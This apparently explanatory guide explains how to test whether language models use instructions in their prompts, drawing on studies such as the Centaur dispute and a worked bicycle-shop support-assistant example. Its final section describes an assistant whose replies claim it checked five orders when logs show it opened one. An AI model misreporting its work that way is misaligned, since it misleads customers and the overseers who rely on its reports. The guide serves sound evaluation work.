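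The seven models are now old, but more recent work finds similar difficulties. *StudentSim* (2026) describes the problem as a "competence paradox", in which a capable model told to play a learner with partial knowledge writes fluent but unreliable student text. It also cites studies in which simulated students solved a different number of problems than real students and made different errors. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where a simulated learner shows knowledge that it shouldn't have.

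It's less clear whether these models are unable to play a weak student or are able to but don't. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) concludes that models cannot effectively suppress what they know. But its prompts included no examples, so the same models might do better with some real students' mistakes to imitate. *StudentSim* argues that the model's habits of reasoning well and being helpful override the description, which would make this an outweighed instruction.

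Part of the difficulty is that making the mistakes a particular child would make is harder than just giving a wrong answer. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 struggled to predict students' incorrect answers, and suggests that current models find this harder than solving the problems. A specially trained 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-3.5 or better, so models can learn at least some of this ability through training.

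A tester who wants to know whether a model uses the instruction should ask for a specific mistake that is easy to imitate. If the prompt says "this student always forgets to carry", the answer to 27 + 15 should be 32. If the model answers 42, the difficulty of imitating children can't explain why.

### Clues left in the prompt: the Centaur dispute

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next key press from a prompt that contains the experiment's instructions, followed by a record of what the participant saw, which keys they pressed and what happened.

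Centaur often predicts people's choices better than cognitive models, which researchers build by hand to explain behaviour in a particular kind of experiment. The dispute is whether Centaur uses the description of the task or relies only on patterns in the key presses. For example, someone who has pressed the same key ten times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about.

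In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) separated the task information from the history of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the prompt contained no task, but did poorly on other tasks when they removed the history. They concluded that much of its advantage came from the order of people's choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that is insensitive to the task.

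Wei Liu and Nai Ding thought Centaur might still have inferred the task from what remained in the prompt, so they ran further tests. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, published online in December 2025, they used the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and changed the prompts in three ways. The first change removed the instructions but kept the record, and the second removed everything except the key presses. The third replaced the instructions with an order to "always output the character J when you see the token '<<'" and to give this rule precedence over all others. That token comes before every key press in the record.

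| Prompt | Compared with cognitive models | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Record without instructions | Better on all four tasks | Significantly worse on all four |
| Key presses only | Significantly better on two of the four | Significantly worse on all four |
| Order to output J, then the record | Better on all four tasks | Significantly worse on all four |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They expected that without instructions, its predictions would be about as good as guessing. But they kept the record of the rounds. In one of the tasks, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The record describes each tree's leaves and branches, names the garden, and gives the points the participant got and the points they would have got by planting the tree. Anyone who read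 a few rounds could work out what the participant was trying to do.

The prompts with only key presses don't have this problem, because nobody could tell from a string of letters that the task was about gardening. Centaur's success with these prompts on two tasks shows that the order of choices can be enough to beat a cognitive model. It doesn't show that Centaur ignores the rest of the record when the prompt includes it, just as a classifier that succeeds with only the hypothesis doesn't show that another model ignores the premise.

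The significant drop from the original prompts suggests that the instructions did contribute something. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context, but point out that the original prompts also resemble its training data more closely. Some of the drop could therefore come from the changed prompts being less familiar.

### Removing the clues one layer at a time

Oh and Gobet tested eight smaller models, trained on the same data as Centaur, in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's predictive success remained after each removal:

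R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of options, and NLL is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Guessing gives an NLL of ln k. R is 1 if the removal makes no difference, 0 if the model then does no better than guessing, and negative if it does worse than guessing. With two options, guessing gives about 0.69, so a model that scores 0.40 with the full prompt and 0.45 without the instructions has an R of 0.24 / 0.29, or about 0.83.

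| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague words in place of what the participant saw and earned | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

Vague phrases like "some points" or "a shape" replaced each trial's content but kept its layout. Removing the instructions alone reduced performance only slightly, as it had for Centaur, while removing the content as well eliminated almost all of it. All eight models showed this pattern.

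The models apparently needed the record of what the participant saw and earned, which made the instructions largely redundant. This counts against the idea that models trained in this way rely mainly on patterns in the key presses. Oh and Gobet say that Xie and Zhu's result for history alone holds on the two sequential-choice tasks Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

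Unfamiliar text may account for some of the loss here too. Records full of "some points" were new to the models, and an R below zero means that they gave the right choice less probability than guessing would. A model whose probabilities reflected the missing information would do no worse than guessing.

A second test avoids the vague words. Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of past trials in two experiments. In the first, each trial asked which of three unrelated objects was the odd one out, so order shouldn't matter. In the second, each offer of money now or later depended on the participant's last answer, so order should matter. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in the first experiment, but it did change them in the second. If a model had simply followed recent key presses, its predictions would probably have changed in both.

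Neither test replaced the instructions with those of a different experiment, so the smaller models may be able to infer the task from the record but unable to follow a new instruction that contradicts it. They are also different models from Centaur, although Oh and Gobet found that several of them predicted choices about as well as it did.

### What the order to output J can show

The instruction to output J replaces the original task with a different one, so Centaur couldn't follow it by guessing the original task. But Liu and Ding scored how well Centaur predicted people's actual choices and didn't report how often it chose J. If the instruction raised the probability of J from 50% to 70% on every trial, Centaur would have responded to it, but the score would show only that its predictions got worse. They did get worse, but they also got worse when the instructions were removed, so the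 score doesn't show whether the instruction to output J had an effect of its own.

The prompt also shows participants breaking the order. They pressed other keys as well as J, even though the order was supposed to take precedence. Centaur was trained to predict what the participant would do next, and if a participant has ignored an order 30 times, the best prediction is that they will ignore it again. A person who fully understood the order would predict the same if asked what the participant would do next.

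So the result doesn't show that Centaur failed to understand the order. A better test would use an instruction that is consistent with the record up to that point and changes only what should happen next. For example, halfway through the gardening task, a tester could add a line to the prompt saying that the two keys have swapped meanings. A reader who understood this would expect the participant to start pressing the other key for the same kind of tree.

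Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, and his colleagues found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that Centaur's extra training made it more like people even on tasks outside its training data, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is some evidence that Centaur had not only memorised its tasks, but they report overall fit to people's behaviour, which could improve even if the model did not use the instructions. Transfer may also be weaker in smaller models. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new ones.

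### What a small effect of removal means

Even if Centaur did not use its instructions at all, the people whose choices it predicts may still have used theirs. After the earlier study with Zhu, Xie (2026) tested this kind of inference in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*. Xie wrote programs to act as participants, so that the true causes of each choice were known, and trained models to predict the programs' choices.

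In one task, a program repeatedly chose among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. In the most relevant version, the program learned only from its rewards and made some choices at random. Xie gave the models each program's real choices alongside another program's rewards. A model that relied on rewards as much as the program did should have become much worse at predicting the program's choices.

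| Predictor | Error with the right rewards | Increase with the wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The program itself | 0.36 | 2.07 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Small transformer | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Llama predicted the choices almost as well as the program that had made them, and guessing would have given an error of 1.39. But when the rewards were wrong, Llama's error rose less than a tenth as much as the program's. Past choices already reflected past rewards, so a model could predict well from the choices. It would have been badly wrong to conclude from Llama's small rise in error that rewards had little effect on the program's choices.

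A separate copy of Llama, trained without seeing rewards, had an error of 0.48. This figure is not interchangeable with the 0.19, because it measures how much can be predicted without rewards, while the 0.19 measures how much a model trained with rewards reacts when they are wrong.

Models that predicted more accurately didn't consistently react more or less like the program. In the drifting task, a simple learning rule predicted less accurately than Llama but reacted more like the program. In another task, where the choices were squares on a grid, Llama predicted more accurately than the rule and also reacted more like the program.

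Xie recommends checking a removal test on simulated data before using it to explain people's behavior. A tester can check an instruction test in a similar way by writing a script that follows the instruction on, say, 30% of items and gives the default output on the rest, then scoring its outputs the same way as the model's. If the measured effect is only 5%, the test misses most of the script's use of the instruction, so a small effect in the real model is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

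### When something else outweighs the instruction

The contradicting key presses in Centaur's prompts resemble the scripted answers in an experiment on chat assistants, *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026). A user tells the assistant to answer "USA" to every question. The researchers then write the assistant's next 1 to 50 answers themselves, all of them "EU", before the model answers a new question on its own.

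The study covered 13 models. Some instructions were to output a fixed phrase like "USA", and others were to write a full reply, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. The models followed the fixed-phrase instructions 27% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for the largest Qwen3 model to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The average for full replies was 43%.

In the tasks that required full replies, Llama 3.1 70B followed the instruction every time after one contradicting answer and almost never after 50. It had clearly processed the instruction, but the contradicting answers came to outweigh it. A tester who looked only at the longest conversations would miss this and could easily conclude that many of these models ignore instructions. A good follow-up test is therefore to reduce the competing material in steps, because a model that ignored the instruction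 all along would fail at every step.

The instruction also gets further from the end of the prompt as the conversation grows, which could weaken its effect. To separate this from the effect of earlier turns that contradict the instruction, a tester could replace those turns with the same number in which the assistant does something unrelated.

The kind of output also matters. Camassa and Shiller ran two more tests on three models. In one, the model had to sort each question into "science" or "humanities" after a series of answers that all said "economics". On average it followed the instruction 43% of the time, close to the 39% for "USA". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals after a series about geography, or the reverse. The averages were 69% and 57%. They conclude that varied answers protect an instruction better than having to think about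 the question, probably because a repeated word is easy to copy.

That holds for GPT-5.2 and the larger Gemma 3 model, but Llama 3.3 did the opposite. It followed the fixed instruction 99% of the time, and the instructions about animals and geography only 73% and 51% of the time, respectively. Camassa and Shiller say Llama's results were too close to the maximum to reveal a difference, which doesn't fit those figures. A tester has reason to be wary of one-word outputs in long conversations, but can't assume that longer outputs are safer for every model.

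Letting the model reason before it answers helped a great deal in the two models they compared:

| Model | Fixed phrases | Full replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% or 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 60% |

The paper's tables give two different figures for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but the gain from turning reasoning on is large with either. If the output doesn't change with reasoning off, the test should therefore be run again with it on. If the model then follows the instruction, it also had the information in the first run. This still leaves open how the model behaves in the mode the operator uses.

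In these conversations, the assistant's own past behaviour competes with the instruction. Two written instructions can also conflict, and this is more common when the system prompt is long.

### When the model declines the request or takes it for a mistake

A model may recognize an instruction but reject it. Some of the fixed phrases in the experiment were ones a model might have reason to prefer or avoid. Claude Opus 4.6 followed orders to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but followed orders to say "I hate being helpful" or "The earth is flat" only 6% of the time. Across all 13 models, the gap was only 12 percentage points.

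Claude's apparent refusal to say things it considers false or objectionable has another possible explanation. When the order was to say "I hate being helpful", the prewritten answers all said "I love being helpful". The two phrases had swapped places, so Claude may have been reluctant to say the first or especially ready to continue the second. Every conversation also contained at least one contradicting answer, so there was no control with the order alone. If Claude says "I hate being helpful" in that control, it is willing to say it, and the prewritten answers are a better explanation for the 6%.

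The gap also nearly disappeared in full replies. When told to work a liking or a dislike of being helpful into an ordinary answer, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction only one percentage point more often for the liking. A general refusal to express the dislike would probably have shown up there too.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning suggests why it didn't comply. After 43 French translations, Hermes-4 considered the request for Russian, decided that the user had probably made a mistake, and answered in French. That was a reasonable guess in a strange conversation, so the French answer is poor evidence that the model ignored the instruction. In another conversation, the same model noted that the earlier "EU" answers were wrong and decided to answer "USA", but still answered "EU". The reasoning can't fully explain that answer, so a tester should treat written reasoning as a source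 of ideas to test.

The natural way to test whether a model discounted a request is to explain the request. Camassa and Shiller told six models that the user had written the earlier answers, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should then take care to follow the instruction. The rate of following the instruction rose from 14% to 54% for Gemma 3 12B and from 8% to 35% for Gemma 3 27B. Three other models' rates rose by between 4 and 17 points, but Llama 3.3's fell from 100% to 52%. Because the results varied so much between models, the average gain of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

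The paper attributes Llama's fall to noise from having only 15 runs at each conversation length. That seems unlikely, because a fall from 15 successes to 8 would rarely happen by chance even at a single length, and averaging over several lengths makes chance less likely still. The explanation given to the model may have confused it, for example by mentioning the "EU" answers as something the user wanted. An explanation should therefore give a reason for the request without naming the competing behaviour, such as "I'm collecting long answers for a leaflet, so please write a full page even though the question is simple."

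Asking a model whether it will follow the instruction is a poor substitute for testing it. When Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict their next answer, the predictions were right 83.5% of the time, largely because models that nearly always copied the earlier answers said that they would. Llama 3.3 predicted in 14% of conversations that it would follow the instruction, but followed it in 93%. Asking for a prediction also changed some models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 41% of conversations when it wasn't asked and 14% when it was, while GPT-5.2 went from 10% to 33%.

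### When the default is the best explanation left

Suppose an assistant uses bullet points in 47 of 50 answers when it has no instruction about layout, and in 47 of 50 when told "Use one paragraph." The tester reads the answers and finds ordinary bullet points, so the scoring isn't the cause. The assistant is also able to write paragraphs, since it correctly turns one of its own lists into a paragraph every time it is asked. The prompt contains a sample answer in bullet points, but removing it only lowers the count to 46. When the tester adds that the text is for a form that can't display lists, the count is 45.

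The best explanation now, at least for these questions, is that the model writes bullet points by default and the instruction hardly affects that. If removing the sample had brought the number down to 10, the sample would have been the cause, and the operator could have fixed the problem by deleting it.

The ability check used a different request from the one under test. If it had repeated "Use one paragraph." in an empty prompt, a failure could have meant either that the assistant couldn't write a paragraph or that it ignored the instruction there too. Where possible, a tester should check the ability in another way, such as by giving the assistant an example to imitate or a text to convert.

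Some null results in earlier studies don't rule out that the model was unable to follow the changed instruction. For example, the smallest Qwen3.5 model may have failed to give the opposite sentiment label because reversing the label in a one-word answer was too hard. The robot policy OpenVLA-OFT provides stronger evidence that a model ignored the change. It kept doing the usual task in LIBERO's Object scenes, even though its training had usually included the other task and it could follow commands in the Goal scenes.

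## Running the test on an assistant with many instructions

A system prompt usually contains several instructions, and its operator may want to know which of them the assistant uses. Suppose an online bicycle shop runs a support assistant with these five:

1. "Never promise a refund."
2. "Leave all decisions about money to the returns team."
3. "Ask for the order number before discussing an order."
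4. "Reply in the customer's language."
5. "End by offering more help."

The shop and its results are invented, but the steps would be the same for a real assistant.

### Planning the run

The tester first ranks the instructions by how much harm ignoring each one would do. The first two come top because a promised refund could cost the shop money. Discussing the wrong order might reveal another customer's details. A reply in the wrong language would be a nuisance, and leaving out the offer of help would hardly matter. The tester has to rank the instructions before seeing the results, because afterwards it's tempting to decide that whatever the assistant ignored wasn't important.

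Each instruction has to be tested on messages it applies to. A question about tyre pressure can't show whether the assistant avoids promising refunds. The tester picks four sets of 200 messages from saved conversations: messages that ask for money back, messages about orders, messages in languages other than English, and messages of any kind. A copy of the assistant answers them, so no customer sees the replies.

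The figure of 200 comes from a sample-size calculation. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, give a standard formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. Rearranged to give the number of messages for each version of the prompt, it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / D²

Here D is the smallest change worth detecting and p is the average of the two compliance rates. The value of z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm the tester will accept, and z₂ on the accepted risk of missing a real effect. Suppose the smallest drop worth detecting is from 90% to 75%, so D is 0.15 and p is 0.825. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, z₂ is 0.84. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96 and n is about 101.

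That is enough for one test, but the tester expects to run five deletions and up to five follow-ups. If no edit had any effect and the tests were independent, ten tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. At 0.5% per test, z₁ rises to 2.81 and n to about 171. Setting n to 200 leaves room for replies that nobody can score. The formula assumes that each version gets different messages, so giving both versions the same messages and comparing their replies in pairs usually requires a smaller n.

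Small effects take far more messages to detect. If the assistant avoids promising a refund in 98% of replies, a drop to 96% would double the number of promises. Detecting that drop would take about 1,140 messages per version, even if it were the only test. Because of the ranking, the tester can use the extra messages to test the refund instruction and keep 200 for the offer of help.

Testing new messages provides more evidence than rerunning old ones. Chun and Elkins tested whether emotional stories sway models' decisions, using nine cases and running each version 20 times per model. By their calculation, 20 runs can reliably detect only differences of about 44 percentage points or more. Pooling 14,618 responses lowers this to 2.2 points, but only if repeated runs of the same nine cases count as separate evidence. The main experiment was cheap, at $5.35 for 16,564 responses from eight models,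 most of them small.

### Deleting each instruction

The tester now runs the original prompt, a version with one instruction reworded, and a version with that instruction deleted. The table gives the share of replies that do what the instruction asks. For the first two instructions, this means not promising a refund.

| Instruction | Original prompt | Instruction reworded | Instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
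| "Never promise a refund." | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| "Leave all decisions about money to the returns team." | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| "Ask for the order number before discussing an order." | 94% | 93% | 44% |
| "Reply in the customer's language." | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| "End by offering more help." | 92% | 91% | 90% |

Only the third deletion made a clear difference. Rewording that instruction had little effect, so the assistant seems to use it. At this point, deleting the other four instructions to shorten the prompt would be a mistake.

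The tester next swaps the instructions that showed no effect. When the tester replaces "Reply in the customer's language." with "Reply in English.", 184 of the 200 replies are in English, compared with none after the paraphrase. The assistant responds to instructions about language, but its default behavior already matches the original instruction.

Replacing the last instruction with "End without offering more help." has much less effect. The offer is missing from 29 replies, compared with 18 after the paraphrase. For 18 messages, the offer is missing only after the swap, and for 7, only after the paraphrase. On its own, this difference would count as significant (p = 0.04 in McNemar's test).

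But this is one of eight tests, counting the five deletions, the two swaps and a joint deletion described below. *Holm's method*, which misses fewer real effects than the Bonferroni correction, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. The three big effects (deleting the request for the order number, swapping the language and the joint deletion) pass easily. The offer of help comes fourth and fails, because its p-value of 0.04 is well above 0.05/5, or 0.01.

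Corrections like these protect against claiming an effect that isn't there, but they make it more likely that an instruction will be called unused just because its effect wasn't significant. A confidence interval is more useful for avoiding that second mistake. Before any correction, the 95% interval for the swap's effect on the offer of help is about 1 to 10 percentage points. The swap may have had a small effect, but the assistant clearly doesn't drop the offer most of the time when told to. Inability doesn't explain this if the assistant can remove the offer from a finished reply on request.

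### When two instructions ask for the same thing

A door with two locks stays shut if someone opens only one of them. The two refund instructions may work in the same way, because either of them tells the assistant not to promise money. Deleting the first leaves the second in place, and the reverse. To check, the tester runs all four combinations:

| | "Leave all decisions about money…" present | "Leave all decisions about money…" deleted |
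|---|---|---|
| "Never promise a refund." present | 98% | 96% |
| "Never promise a refund." deleted | 97% | 54% |

Without either instruction, the assistant promises a refund in 46% of its replies. This is a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of two or more changes and so shows how the effect of one instruction depends on the other. "Never promise a refund." adds 1 percentage point when the other instruction is present and 42 when it is absent. The difference between those effects, −41 points, is the *interaction*.

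Swapping only the first instruction for "Promise a refund to anyone who asks" would have shown this less clearly. The new instruction would have conflicted with the second, and the result would have depended on which one the assistant prioritized.

A tester could just about run all 32 combinations of keeping or deleting five instructions, but twenty instructions have more than a million. It takes fewer runs to read the prompt, group the instructions that ask for similar things and delete each group together. The tester can also add each instruction alone to a prompt with no others. If two instructions each have a large effect when added alone but hardly any when deleted alone, they are probably duplicates.

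Chun and Elkins ran into duplicated instructions in a real experiment. Each of their cases has an answer that follows from written rules. In one, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680. The prompt also includes either an emotional story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length. They measured how much more often models approve the request with the story than with the neutral passage.

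The difference was −0.4 percentage points with an explicit order to ignore the story. It was +1.0 points when the order was removed and the story was labelled simply as the applicant's statement. Both 95% intervals included zero. But the rules for loans still made hardship stories inadmissible, and the rules for the other cases had similar clauses, so deleting the order left its content in the prompt.

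They therefore used a two-by-two design, varying whether the rules contained these clauses and whether the story stood in its own labelled block or among the facts of the case. The eight models gave 10,473 usable responses.

| Clauses in the rules | Place of the story | Effect of the story on approvals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Separate block | −0.8 points | −4.3 to +2.6 |
| Present | Among the facts | +1.1 points | −2.5 to +4.8 |
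| Removed | Separate block | −0.3 points | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Removed | Among the facts | +2.4 points | −1.1 to +5.8 |

On average, removing the clauses raised the story's effect by 0.9 points, and moving the story raised it by 2.3. The interaction between the two changes was 0.8. Chun and Elkins conclude that neither the clauses nor the separate block explains why the models resisted the stories.

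That is probably right about each of the two factors, but the design doesn't show whether the models needed to be told. No version removed both the clauses and the explicit order, and the standard prompt had another line telling the model to ignore anything marked inadmissible. Every version therefore kept at least one of the three. The last estimate lies within the ±3 points that Chun and Elkins had chosen as negligible, as they say, but its interval reaches 5.8. The share of responses that failed to follow the required format also rose from 5.5% in the first row to 12.4% in the last, which could distort the comparison if the failures weren't random. A tester should always report how many replies each version lost.

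The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the first experiment. The main text says all eight models ran without the explicit order, while an appendix says only open models did.

The models might have ignored the stories even with every prohibition removed, because a score of 672 is below 680 whatever the applicant's circumstances. Swapping the instruction for a different one, such as an order to treat hardship as grounds for approval, would better test whether the models use it. The closest the study comes to this is an order to approve regardless, which raised approvals from 34% to 85%. Seven of the eight models largely complied, while Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. This is a useful positive control because it shows that an order in the prompt can change the decisions of most of these models.

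### Tracing a single reply

Sometimes an operator has one particular reply and wants to know which instruction produced it. A tester can calculate the score from *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* for each instruction in turn. From its description, the formula is

removal score = max(0, (q − q₋ₛ) / q)

where q is the share of runs that give the original answer with the full prompt, and q₋ₛ is the share after removing part s. Each version gets ten runs, of which at least five must give a usable answer, and the original answer must appear in at least 70% of the runs with the full prompt.

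Suppose a customer writes that a bicycle arrived with a bent wheel, and the assistant asks for the order number in nine of ten runs. After the tester deletes the third instruction, two runs fail with an error, and the assistant asks for the number in two of the other eight. Both versions meet the rules, and the score is (0.9 − 0.25) / 0.9, or about 0.72. This figure is rough but good enough to identify the most likely cause.

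Like any test that deletes one instruction at a time, the score can miss an instruction's effect when another instruction produces the same behavior. If the assistant declines to promise a refund in all ten runs, and still declines in all ten after the tester deletes either refund instruction alone, both instructions score zero. If it declines in only four of ten runs after the tester deletes both, the pair scores 0.6.

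### Writing up the results

The report to the operator should say which edit the tester made, on which messages, and how much the replies changed.

| Tempting claim | Claim that the results support |
|---|---|
| The assistant always asks for the order number. | Deleting the instruction cut the share of replies that asked first from 94% to 44% on 200 saved messages. |
| The language instruction is useless. | Deleting it made almost no difference on these messages, but the assistant switched to English in 92% of replies when told to. |
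| The assistant ignores the instruction to offer help. | It usually offers help whatever the prompt says. Telling it not to changed at most about one reply in ten. |
| One of the refund instructions can go. | Either one alone kept promises to 3–4% of replies, compared with 2% for both. The test was too small to show whether keeping both is better. |

The last row matters most to the shop. Promising a refund in 4% of replies instead of 2% might be expensive, so it would be sensible to keep both instructions until the shop can compare them in a larger test.

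The write-up also needs the date and the exact model version. In a side experiment, Chun and Elkins had to replace some models because the providers had changed which versions they offered. Results from other models are a poor substitute for testing the assistant in use. In one deliberately ambiguous case about a student's "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8 points on average across eight models, but by 50 in Llama 3 8B. Chun and Elkins treat the 50-point rise as something to investigate further, since it was the largest of many comparisons.

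### Instructions that conflict

Suppose the shop adds a sixth instruction: "Answer every question in your first reply." A customer asks when an order will arrive. The assistant can't both ask for the order number first and answer in its first reply. If it answers right away, deleting the third instruction won't change its reply, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the assistant never uses that instruction.

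Geng and colleagues used a good set of comparisons for this: each demand alone, both together with neither given priority, and both together with each given priority in turn. The second comparison is easy to forget, but without it you can't tell whether a model followed a demand because of its priority or because it matched the model's default. For example, all six models they tested favored lower case over capitals by default, and more sentences over fewer.

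Giving an instruction priority didn't work very well. When the priority demand was in the system prompt and the conflicting one was in the user's message, the models followed only the priority demand in 10% to 46% of responses on average. Telling GPT-4o to always follow the priority demand raised its rate from 47% to 64% on short prompts. Familiar social ranks sometimes worked better than the system prompt's rank over the user's message. Among GPT-4o mini's responses that met exactly one demand, 48% met the priority demand when it came from the system prompt, but 70% did when it came from a "CEO" and the other came from an "intern". These models are now old, so a tester should reuse the design but not assume that the rates still apply.

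The models seldom mentioned the conflict, with rates ranging from 0.1% of responses for Qwen-7B to 20% for Llama 70B. Models may be able to detect a conflict even when they don't mention it. For *ConInstruct*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, He, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 detailed requests and added contradictions, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms.

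When the models simply received the requests, they showed little of that ability. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the models tested, alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking what the user wanted in 36% and resolving the conflict itself and saying so in 9%.

A tester can ask a capable model to list the conflicts in a system prompt before the run. The model will miss some, especially conflicts between instructions of different kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% on conflicts within one kind, such as two limits on length, but 75% on conflicts between kinds, such as a required phrase that contains a forbidden word.

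A conflict may also help to explain a puzzling result about confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions worth one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is λ, answering pays only when the chance of being right is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51%, and only 19% of its decisions matched the best choice given its stated confidence.

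Wang and colleagues then told the models to use this confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, which changed almost nothing. The models behaved badly with and without the extra instruction, so neither it nor the scoring rule, which already implied it, was having much effect. This differs from the refund case, where the desired behaviour remained after one of the duplicated instructions was removed.

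They attribute this to a deep tendency to answer. That may be true, but both versions of their prompt also told the model to provide its "best answer", which could easily make it less likely to abstain. Deleting that phrase would be a simple way to test the explanation. Another option is to stop relying on the instruction. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to the models' stated confidence afterwards, GPT-5 nano's score on the hard questions, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The bicycle shop could similarly have its software block any reply that promises a refund.

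### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the assistant's earlier replies become part of the context. Suppose a customer asks about a second order in the sixth message, and the tester wants to know whether the third instruction makes the assistant ask for that order's number. The tester can check this in two ways, which measure different things.

The tester can replay the first five exchanges exactly as they happened, delete the instruction and compare only the next reply. This keeps x fixed. But if the saved conversation shows the assistant asking for the first order number, the assistant may imitate that and ask again even without the instruction. The tester should therefore also try transcripts in which the subject hasn't come up.

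The tester can instead rerun the whole conversation from the start, with a script for the customer's side. That removes the old clues, but the two conversations may differ by the second reply, and the script may no longer fit the assistant's replies. A difference in the sixth reply could then come directly from the instruction or from something the assistant said earlier. Rerunning the conversation measures the instruction's total effect, which is often what an operator cares about, but it doesn't show how the effect came about.

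The sample size has to count conversations as well as replies, because replies in the same conversation tend to be alike. If each conversation has m replies and the correlation between them is r, then N replies are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 conversations of ten replies each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 replies are worth about 54. Adding conversations helps more than making them longer.

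### Agents that use tools

If the assistant can look up orders, send parts or pay refunds, the test needs simulated tools, because swapping in an instruction such as "Promise a refund to anyone who asks" might lead it to pay real money. The tester also has to reset the order database before every run, or changes made in the first run will affect what the assistant finds in the second.

Repeated runs are more likely to differ when an agent takes more steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and has a 5% chance of choosing differently at each one, about 64% of repeated runs will differ from the first even with an unchanged prompt (1 − 0.95²⁰). So if most runs change after an edit, the cause could easily be ordinary variation. To check, a tester needs several runs of the original prompt and several of a paraphrase.

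One early change can also alter every step after it. Suppose the target instruction is "Check the warranty date before ordering a replacement part." Without it, the agent skips the check, orders a part, learns that the part is out of stock and spends ten more steps looking for another supplier. Counting every different step would make one skipped check look like a dozen effects. It is better to score each run once, on whether the agent checked the date before ordering, and to record separately how the run ended.

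To find which step the instruction affects, the tester can replay a saved log up to the step before the order and compare only the next action with and without the instruction. The saved steps may contain hints, as they may in saved conversations. For example, if the agent has just opened the page with the warranty date, the log is a poor test of whether it would have looked for the date.

### When the report follows the instruction but the work doesn't

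The most worrying pattern is when an edit changes what the assistant says it did but not what it did. Suppose a customer suspects a duplicate charge, and the tester changes the target instruction from "Check the customer's last five orders" to "Check only the latest order." The tester runs each version 100 times and compares the log with the reply in each run.

| | "Check the customer's last five orders." | "Check only the latest order." |
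|---|---|---|
| Log shows that the assistant opened only the latest order | 91 runs | 94 runs |
| Reply claims to have checked five orders | 88 runs | 0 runs |

The assistant did almost the same work under both instructions but changed its claim to match each one. Since 91 and 88 add up to 179, in at least 79 of the 100 runs under the first instruction the assistant must have made one check but claimed five. The tester should count these runs directly, because they show the assistant claiming checks it didn't make. A tester who read only the replies would think the assistant had followed the instruction, as in Shin's example of the fifty files.

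If the replies had said "I checked your latest order", the assistant would have done less than the operator wanted but accurately described what it checked. If they had said only "I found no duplicate charge", the customer might have been misled, but the assistant wouldn't have made a false claim about its work. GPT-4o's failure to mention conflicting demands is closer to the second case.

Even the pattern in the table needs checking. The page for the latest order might also show the previous four, which would make the claim true. The log might leave out some lookups. Another instruction might limit the assistant to one lookup per customer, which would explain the missing lookups but not the false claim. The assistant may also be unable to find older orders, so the tester should ask it in a separate run to open one by its number. If it can, the log is complete, and the page shows only the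 latest order, then the assistant did less than it reported.
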